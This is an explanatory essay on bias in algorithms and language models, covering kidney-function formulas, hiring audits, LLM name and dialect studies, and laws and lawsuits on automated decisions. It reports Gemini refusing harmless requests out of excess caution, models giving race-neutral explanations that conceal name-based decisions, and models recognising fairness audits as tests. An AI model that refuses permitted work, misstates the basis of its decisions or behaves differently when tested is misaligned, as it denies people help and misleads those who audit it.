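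Craig Merritt learned in 2023 that he would get credit for four years of waiting, and he received a kidney a few days later, the American Kidney Fund reports. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay. The study HealthDay describes found that the policy led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the increase came right after the change and then leveled off, which makes sense for a one-time correction.

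The transplant network's own two-year report, OPTN (2024), found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list had risen by 3.2 percentage points. It also found fewer deaths among Black candidates on the list, but deaths had fallen in every other group too, so the policy may not be the cause.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one transplant center. Only 109 received credit for extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed to qualify. Others had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Patients who had seen doctors regularly were presumably more likely to have these results, so the repair may have worked least well for those who had received the least care.

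Removing race from the formula for estimating kidney function didn't make it exact. When researchers compared formulas with direct measurements in 2021, the commonly used formula that included race overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 points. The new formula without race underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. The underestimate helps Black patients who need a transplant, but it could also lead doctors to give Black patients too low a dose of a drug. Adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

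### Is bias the wrong problem?

In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that even a successful repair can do harm. To make facial recognition equally accurate for everyone, a company has to collect more images of the people underrepresented in its data, and those people then become easier to watch. Worse, they thought, people trying to remove bias assume that the system will be built, and their work distracts from the question of whether it should be.

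In January 2019, for example, IBM released a collection of nearly a million photographs to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. NBC News reported that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that the people in them had not agreed to this use.

Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued in *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) that computer scientists had copied the flaws of American discrimination law. They look for one faulty algorithm, much as a court looks for one guilty employer. They usually consider race and sex separately, and they study how one group came to be disadvantaged without asking how another came to be advantaged. Applied to the hospital, her argument would raise the question of why white patients could more easily get surgery and see specialists, which changing the software's target does not address.

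Powles and Nissenbaum are persuasive about surveillance but much less so about the hospital. Someone had to choose who would get the nurses, and refusing to use software would have left that choice to doctors, or to whoever asked most insistently. Mullainathan similarly said in *Keeping Algorithms Fair* (Communications of the ACM) that a biased algorithm should make people worry even more about the human decisions around it. Witnesses are also a poor alternative to facial recognition. Their mistaken identifications contributed to about two-thirds of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

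The engineers' reply is incomplete, because the existing process is not always as bad as the software. The hospital study shows that doctors who had a biased score did little to correct it, but it does not show whom they would have chosen without one. Before facial recognition, the police had no way to compare a blurry image of a shoplifter with a photo of every driver in Michigan. If Detroit had refused the software, its police probably would not have arrested Williams.

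Ali Alkhatib, an anthropologist and computer scientist, gave another reason to prefer people to algorithms in The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020). He agreed that officials are often biased, but pointed out that the public can vote out the politicians who employ them and protest at local meetings, while Facebook isn't accountable to its users in these ways. This is a good argument about police officers and judges, but it doesn't apply to the doctors and recruiters whom most of this software assists, because the public doesn't elect their employers.

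### When to repair and when to refuse

Repair is most likely to work when somebody can measure what matters. Doctors can measure kidney function directly by injecting a harmless substance and timing how quickly the kidneys remove it, so they could tell how wrong each formula was. The hospital's new target, a count of chronic illnesses, is less reliable because it includes only diagnosed illnesses, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. The repaired score therefore probably still understates some Black patients' needs, though by less than the score based on cost did.

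Ordinary checks may not reveal a bad target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test would have approved cost as a target, because it reliably measures how much care people use. For software that is supposed to recognize criminals by their faces, no better target exists, so refusal is the only sensible answer.

The choice also depends on whether people accept the system's purpose. Hardly anyone objects to finding sick patients, so a more accurate search is an improvement, but people who object to mass surveillance have reason to fear a more accurate version. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, welcomed the partial repair of Optum's software but insisted that in many cases nobody should use an algorithm at all.

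Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest some warning signs in a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood include in their set of course readings, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. One is that race influences nearly every piece of information the model uses. Another is that earlier repairs failed because people changed their behavior to get around them. But race probably influences most of the information in an insurance claim, and changing Optum's target still helped a great deal. The first sign therefore seems a better reason to examine a system more closely than to abandon it.

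The case for a ban is stronger when people cannot refuse the technology. Someone who dislikes unlocking a phone with their face can use a passcode, and a company whose software keeps failing will lose customers. Williams had no practical way to keep his license photo out of a police search. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition.

A right to refuse is little use to someone the software failed to select for help. A patient with five chronic illnesses and a low score needed a way to ask for a place in the program, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that many people don't know health care uses such scores. CU Anschutz explains that the transplant network required hospitals to search their waiting lists for everyone the old formula might have delayed, rather than relying on patients to ask. A patient could therefore be credited with years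 of waiting time without having heard of the formula.

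## Do language models discriminate in the way the books describe?

Optum could repair its hospital software by changing the target, but a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such target. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. They then adjust it to be helpful and avoid open prejudice, partly by having people rate its answers. An employer can then paste in a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant, and a bank can use the same model to assess a loan.

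Pymetrics built its models for particular jobs, from records that researchers could examine. General language models aren't made for hiring, so their developers chose no proxy that critics could question. Any prejudice could come from the training text or from the people who rated the model's answers, and it could affect every organization that uses the model.

The four books are about older systems, but their arguments lead to different predictions about language models. If O'Neil is right that models repeat past decisions, a language model should favor white men, as employers have in the past. If Noble is right, it should repeat the web's stereotypes, especially about Black women. If Benjamin is right, training a model to sound fair is likely to hide its discrimination without removing it. Broussard would first ask whether the model can identify good employees at all, which most audits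 of bias don't test.

### Two names on one résumé

Most researchers test language models the way they have long tested employers, by submitting identical applications under different names. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, for example, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé twice for a technology job at Meta and told it that more than 200 people would apply for 20 interviews. The résumé listed about 20 years of technical work, mostly in the military, and a degree in electrical engineering.

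The model recommended an interview when the applicant was named Tamika Williams, citing transferable core skills. It recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker, citing the military background and an outdated résumé format. Neither explanation mentioned race or sex.

One pair of applications proves little, because another white man's name might have produced a yes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The two applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The oldest of the 14 models tested, GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave these answers.

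| GPT-3.5's decisions on whether to call the applicant | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the white name | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 |

The last two rows differ by 510 pairs, so white names got a yes 2.1 percentage points more often. Human employers had almost the same gap in the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, although Gao and colleagues prefer an adjusted figure of 1.6 points. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.9 points, as one would expect from O'Neil's argument.

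### Dialect and ranking in 2024

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues changed the applicant's English instead of the name. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, and also used unpaired tweets. The opening of one tweet, "I be so happy when I wake up," became "I am so happy when I wake up." They tested which descriptions 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, associated with the writer.

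When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favorable words, such as "brilliant." Text in African American English that didn't mention race elicited words such as "lazy." Across the models, these hidden associations most resembled the stereotypes that Americans had reported in a 1933 study. The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they favored conviction 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. For people guilty of murder, they favored the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

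Courts don't convict people on the basis of tweets about unrelated subjects such as bad dreams, so these figures don't predict the outcomes of real trials. But tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that unusual English alone could not explain the result.

The study is the best evidence here for Benjamin's prediction. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been adjusted using human ratings, and found that open stereotypes had become much more favorable while hidden ones had hardly changed. They also warn that such training is associated with stronger hidden prejudice, but the increase in this comparison was small enough to be due to chance, so the training seems to have concealed the prejudice without making it worse.

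Later work suggests the problem persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports dialect prejudice in models from ten institutional and national settings, which linked African American English to words such as "shady" and "aggressive." It measured the probabilities that models assigned to words, not the decisions they made. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to two possible causes. African American English makes up less than 0.2 percent of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it. The programs that score a model's answers during training also tend to give standard English higher scores.

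The other well-known study from 2024 tested software that ranks résumés without writing anything. The software turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then ranks the résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 names. The models favored white names in 85.1 percent of cases and women's names in 11.1 percent, and Black men's names did worst.

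The 85.1 percent appears to be the share of combinations of model and occupation in which white names had a significant advantage, which would be 23 of 27. The advantage might have been small in each. People could easily misread the figure as a white applicant's chance of beating a Black one.

The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. They first used white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in text as the Black names, to reflect the American population. When they matched the frequencies differently, the race favored in most cases could change. Some of the apparent racial preference may therefore be a preference for familiar names, which would still put applicants with unfamiliar names at a disadvantage.

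### Newer models often favor women and Black applicants

Gao and colleagues found no significant advantage for white names in any of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most favored women. The table shows six models for which they report both gaps.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | White names, 2.12 points | Men, 1.92 points |
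| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | Women, 5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, 1.04 points | Women, 2.12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black names, 0.67 points | Women, 0.18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, 0.37 points | None detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

They suggest that developers first overcorrected for the prejudice in the training text and then got closer to neutral. The pattern fits this explanation, but they observed only the models' answers and included only one model from before 2024.

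Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in the same direction. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models they tested treated applicants almost equally. The researchers then kept the instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, its locations and a description of its culture. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black applicants for interviews at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white applicants with the same résumé. In a smaller model from Mistral, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The largest gaps reached 12 points, and they always favored Black applicants and women.

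The researchers tested whether the models were responding to language from Meta's careers page about wanting people from all backgrounds. Deleting that language made little difference, and a description of Palantir's culture had a similar effect to Meta's. Asking for reasons before the decision removed the racial gap in the three commercial models, but the gap returned when the researchers added that only the top 10 percent of applicants should get an interview.

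This is discrimination too. Todd Baker would have the same complaint as a Black applicant whom GPT-3.5 turned down because of his name. This bias is the reverse of what O'Neil's argument predicts, but it fits Benjamin's broader claim that a product can discriminate while appearing fair. The researchers searched the models' explanations for any mention of race or gender and found none, so an employer who read them would have noticed nothing wrong. This was true even for 63 résumés on which Claude's decision had changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex.

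Other audits from the same period found that models disadvantaged the groups the books discuss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini and found effects that varied with the model and the job. For example, Gemini gave lower results for Black men in human resources and Hispanic men in fraud work. The audit made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

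In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten cases, the average estimate was higher for the men's versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. For GPT-4o-mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

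Wording contributed as well as names, because the men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic." When the researchers made the wording identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as experts. Differences by race were less consistent. A company's software could therefore recommend more women for interviews and then suggest paying them less.

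### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the models, which developers train on different text and ratings, and some comes from the task. A model may have to make a yes-or-no decision, suggest a salary or rank applicants, and an applicant's dialect may affect the answer in a way that a name doesn't.

The design of the test matters as well. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions and rank four candidates, for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. Of their 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups, about two would look significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. None was significant after they corrected for this. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points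 higher on a five-point scale, while being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in the ranking. The effect of list position was at least as large as any racial difference they measured in the rankings.

When four candidates differed only in their names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a test of fairness. The equal rankings may not have been a response to being tested, because the models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, and a tie is the right answer for otherwise identical applications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on candidates whose qualifications also differed. Only 2 percent of the models' descriptions of those requests identified them as tests.

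This is encouraging but limited evidence about fairly recent models. The researchers used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, and they could not rule out small penalties in the rankings for loans and medical care. Their prompts were also short, like the ones that produced almost no bias for Karvonen and Marks, so the results don't show that the same models would be fair if a page about company culture were added to the prompt.

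An average gap can also hide how often a name changes the result. In Gao and colleagues' data, the small model Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3 percentage points, but it gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. Roughly 2,180 of these answers favored the Black name and 1,460 favored the white one. If the two numbers had been equal, the audit would have found no bias, even though the name would still have determined whether thousands of applicants got a call.

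Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed mostly the same whatever the name, but the praise and criticism sometimes changed. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, these changes made the outcomes less stable but didn't consistently hurt one group. They warn that ordinary fairness audits might miss this instability.

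### Removing race inside the model

Deleting names from résumés would not stop a model from inferring race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored applicants in alumni groups from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those in groups from Georgetown or Emory. They tried to remove the information about race inside the model instead.

A model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average numbers for descriptions of Black and white people and used the difference as a scale for race. They then set every applicant to the midpoint. If Black applicants averaged 2 on this scale and white applicants 6, everyone would get 4. They did the same for gender. In the four open models they tested, the gaps, including the one between colleges, fell below 2.5 points.

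An employer that pays to use GPT-4o can't do this, because OpenAI doesn't give customers access to the model's internal numbers. The method can also have side effects. In one model, it raised the share of applicants accepted from 54 to 67 percent. Raising white applicants' acceptance rate to that of Black applicants would close a 12-point gap but raise the overall rate by only 6 points, so the change probably affected more than racial bias.

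### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often answer worries about bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people and simulated AI recommendations. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates, all apparently men. Two qualified candidates were white, two equally qualified ones were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified.

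Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI recommended only white or only nonwhite candidates for a well-paid job, the recommended group got two of the three places about 90 percent of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor tended to move toward them when the AI strongly favored nonwhite candidates for these jobs.

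The experiment makes following the AI look a little worse than it was. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant passing over a better candidate, and anyone who chose both recommended candidates automatically favored those candidates' group. Recruiters who have to work with the people they choose might be more careful, and judges often departed from their risk scores. But the participants had about as much time per résumé as many recruiters do, and those with hiring experience were not detectably better at resisting the AI's recommendations. Keeping people involved, as Broussard recommends, will not help much if they mostly approve what the computer suggests.

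Participants who first took a test of their unconscious racial associations seemed to choose up to 13 percent more candidates who went against stereotypes. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is only a reason to investigate further.

### Gemini's Founding Fathers

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of America's Founding Fathers got images of people of color. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Musk also accused the company of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (The Tribune). Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

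Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that people who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity, so Google had tuned the software to show a range. But Google had failed to exclude requests for which a range made no sense, and the software had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

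AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* describes users' complaints that the tool was biased against white people, an accusation that later contributed to a US government order against "woke" AI. Robertson wrote in The Verge that image generators had a history of exaggerating racial and gender stereotypes, and that Google's apparent attempt to counter this had caused problems of its own.

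Both accounts are partly right. Google had deliberately changed how the software portrayed race, and the pictures were wrong. But it was trying to solve a real problem, close to the one Noble described when she searched for "professor style" and found nobody who looked like her. A picture of a professor can show someone of any race, but the people who signed the Declaration of Independence are known. Google treated both kinds of request the same way, which was reasonable only for the first. This resembles Benjamin's technological benevolence, in which a well-meant fix creates a new problem, except that the people complaining were mostly not the ones she had in mind.

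### What the authors say about generative AI

Noble's main worry about chatbots is that people trust them too much. In a late 2025 interview with Wakelee-Lynch, in *The Questions For AI*, she pointed out that a search engine at least gives a ranked list of sources, while a chatbot gives one answer in a humanlike voice. People get good answers to simple questions and then trust the chatbot with difficult ones. She also said that language models are only a little more than 50 percent reliable. No single figure could cover every subject, and this one looks much too low for the best current models on most ordinary questions.

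She told the podcast My Robot Teacher that she had tested an early version of ChatGPT on subjects she knew well. It invented articles, some of them credited jointly to scholars she knew disliked each other. A student would not have known that. Her point still holds when errors are rarer, because readers then check less often and are less likely to catch one.

Noble was also suspicious of the warnings that chatbots now attach to questions about race. She thinks they excuse designers by suggesting that the question is discriminatory and the product is not. Hofmann and colleagues' results partly support her, since models whose statements about African Americans were positive still showed bias against their dialect. But a warning can be useful to someone whose question is based on a stereotype.

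Benjamin's objections to AI's wealthy promoters and Broussard's concern that AI worsens inequality don't depend on whether a particular model favors one name over another.

Noble told the podcast that if she could rewrite *Algorithms of Oppression*, she would say more explicitly that nobody can remove all bias from technology. She would rather ask what a system is biased toward, and she is happy for it to be biased toward civil rights. That approach is sensible for deciding what a search engine should show first, but harder to apply to hiring. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favored Black applicants and women, and Todd Baker could reasonably ask for a system that ignored his name.

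## Can audits and laws hold automated decisions to account?

O'Neil proposes to remedy unfair systems by auditing them. She learned how before founding her auditing firm, when she helped the attorney general of Illinois with a case against a payday lender that used very little mathematics. The lender made its customers buy insurance nobody used. The legal limit on interest was about 36 percent a year, she told the SuperDataScience Podcast, but with the insurance included the loans cost more than 500 percent. The lender's employees said under oath that they had forgotten how the business ran, so O'Neil worked it out from the company's data and drew a graph for the judge. The lender settled, and she helped calculate the refunds.

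The lender was following rules, and the data showed how those rules affected people. So O'Neil describes her work as auditing bureaucracies, whether they consist of people or software. She was frustrated that her graph had no further use once the case was over. She thinks regulators should make every lender report the same figure each quarter, and make every employer report whether its hiring software disadvantages people by sex, race or age.

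She also wants organizations to monitor many measures at once, as a pilot does in a cockpit, because she saw in finance how easily people can game a single number. Banks relied on value at risk, which in one version is the loss a bank should exceed on no more than 5 percent of days. If a trader made a bet that earned a little money on 96 days out of 100 and lost $1 billion on each of the other four, the measure would show no risk, because the losses would fall within the 5 percent of days it excludes.

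O'Neil's firm, ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing), opened in October 2016. She expected companies to hire her because they feared discrimination lawsuits, but Donald Trump won the presidency a month later and the fear faded. Much of her work has been for law firms and state attorneys general instead. She says her private clients disappeared after Trump's reelection.

Her most disputed client was HireVue, which sells software for video interviews. In 2019 a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the software's analysis of applicants' faces. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped this feature and that ORCAA had found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it covered only one use of the software and had not examined the facial analysis.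 ORCAA may have competently answered the question it was given, but HireVue's announcement made the answer sound much broader than it was.

In 2026 O'Neil told people in Massachusetts who were considering an audit law that some of her competitors would "literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee." She has a commercial interest in this warning, since she charges more than they do. But she also proposes requiring auditors, including her own firm, to publish their methods and code, even if a client's results stay private. Under that rule, readers of HireVue's announcement could have seen what ORCAA had tested. Frazier and O'Neil (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, discussed the related danger that an audit can give people a false sense of security.

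### Why a group can prove what one applicant can't

O'Neil points out that a woman rejected by biased software might have been rejected for a good reason anyway. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the software advances 300 men and 200 women. Luck would produce a gap that large about once in four million tries, so the software is almost certainly biased. If it had treated women as it treated men, it would have rejected 700 women instead of 800.

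About 100 women therefore missed out on an interview because of bias, but nobody can tell which 100. Each rejected woman can show only a one-in-eight chance that bias was the reason, and a civil court normally requires better than even odds. If all 800 rejected women sue together, they can prove that the system is biased. A court that valued a lost interview at $4,000 could award them $400,000 in total, or $500 each.

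Most people who have been harmed can't afford the data and analysis that such proof requires. In 2025, after a TikTok representative asked O'Neil for the third time to help defend the company against claims that it harmed young women, she decided she would rather work for the other side. She started a nonprofit, OCEAN (the ORCAA Collaborative Expert Assistance Network), which analyzes data for lawyers who represent people harmed by technology. Its work includes helping a lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots. She says lawyers readily accept free help, but it is hard to get foundations to pay for it.

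Occasionally one person can prove discrimination on their own. An applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, was rejected when she gave her real date of birth, but got an interview when she applied again with a later one. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued, alleging that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to the people it had turned away. Her test worked because the rule was crude. A second application with a different name or age would reveal much less about software that weighed hundreds of details.

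### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor check it every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects people from that group divided by the highest rate for any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the federal guideline on selection rates.

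The city's law doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, though anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence. The law also covers only race and sex, not age or disability.

For software that gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score. But few employers can interview half their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews, the one that matters to applicants, is 0.25.

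Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits, because they knew of no central list. They found 116, and 53 percent of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure makes the results look worse than they are, because each report contains many ratios, some of them for very small groups. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, collected 13 different reports, in which 96 percent of the 386 ratios were above 0.8.

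Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose software advances 200 of 400 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, and another 100 applicants did not give their race. If the white rate stays at 50 percent, the ratio for Black applicants depends heavily on how many of those 100 people are Black and how many of those Black applicants advanced.

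| Applicants of unknown race | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audits | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| 20 are Black, and none of them advanced | 45 of 120 | 0.75 |
| All 100 are Black, and none advanced | 45 of 200 | 0.45 |

Under the extreme assumption in the last row, 70 percent of the ratios Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share fell to 28 percent. So the audits neither rule out substantial bias nor show that it was common.

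Some audits were nearly worthless. If an employer has too few records, the law allows its auditor to use test data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had created applicants' scores with a random number function. O'Neil's complaint that teacher scores were random was exaggerated, but it would have been true of the scores in these audits.

Of the 391 employers in *Null Compliance*, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that applicants are supposed to see. The employers that posted nothing may not have broken the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human judgment. Each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring, so a company can say that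 its recruiters make the decisions even if, like the participants in the résumé experiment, they nearly always follow the software.

The city has hardly checked whether companies comply. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that 75 percent of test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department has agreed to train its staff and handle complaints better, and the law firm DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement.

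### *Mobley v. Workday*

In 2023 Derek Mobley brought a major American lawsuit over hiring software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

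In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes four others who said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. More than 15,000 people have since joined. People who are rejected everywhere are the most likely to join such a suit, so their stories can't show how Workday's software treats older applicants in general, even though hundreds of rejections look suspicious.

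Workday argued that federal law lets current employees, but not job applicants, sue over an age policy's unequal effects. Two federal appeals courts had said the same, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin ruled against the company in March 2026. On July 6 she refused to let it appeal immediately because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, as Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) explains. A higher court could still reject the age claim.

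In June Lin had also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for illness, such as gaps in employment history. Workday told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026). This doesn't answer the claim, because a gap in employment can look relevant to qualifications and still reveal cancer treatment.

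The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday also didn't have to hand over records of its customers' applicants, because those records belong to the customers. The applicants may have to seek them from hundreds of employers.

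On November 10, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each employer decides whether and how to use them. The argument is serious because an average across employers might not be accurate for any of them. For example, the pymetrics software passed the federal guideline overall but failed it for a tenth of the jobs. But if Lin breaks up the group, each applicant will face the one-in-eight problem alone.

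Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates.

### New laws in the states and Europe

In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law than New York City's. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions and to assess their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to revise it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They could agree only to postpone it to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the law, and a federal court suspended enforcement in April. Colorado replaced the law on May 14, before it took effect.

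The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. If software materially influences an important decision that goes against someone, the company must explain the decision and offer human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but LawFuel reports that the court's suspension covers it too, so it may be unenforceable for some time.

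Colorado's new approach is almost the reverse of New York's. An explanation would have helped Kyle Behm, who learned about his personality test only through a friend. But a biased system can give every rejected person a plausible explanation, as Claude did when it told Todd Baker that his résumé format was outdated. The bias would show only in a comparison of many applicants, which Colorado no longer requires.

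Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and it specifically forbids using zip codes as a proxy for race. Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills. In the podcast, O'Neil welcomed new laws in both states that she said would take effect in 2027, many of which require audits. She wasn't sure whether the Illinois law covered systems other than AI. If it doesn't, it won't cover the simple questionnaires that she considers the most frightening systems.

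The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, combines the two approaches. Companies that make software for hiring, lending or education must check their data for bias, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Someone harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation. But makers of hiring and lending software can generally certify it themselves, without the independent auditor that New York requires.

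These duties were supposed to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. They will now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. Older European data protection law already gives people some protection by restricting automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a company producing credit scores is itself making such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A company in that position can't simply reply, as Workday does, that its customers make the decisions.

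### The federal campaign against disparate impact

In his April 2025 order against disparate impact rules, President Trump argued that the rules all but force employers to consider race, because an employer whose results differ by race faces a lawsuit even if it meant no harm. New Haven, Connecticut, did consider race when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a lawsuit if it promoted almost no Black candidates. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the mostly white firefighters who had passed.

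Defenders of disparate impact reply that employers can already justify a test by showing that it predicts job performance. A 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. Their best argument is that proving intent is nearly impossible when a model learned its rule from data and nobody chose it. This applies to white men too, since Todd Baker would struggle to show that anyone at the company meant to reject him for his race.

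The order has greatly affected enforcement. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing its own guidance on hiring software, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close the remaining complaints that relied only on disparate impact. But a president can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits like Mobley's can continue.

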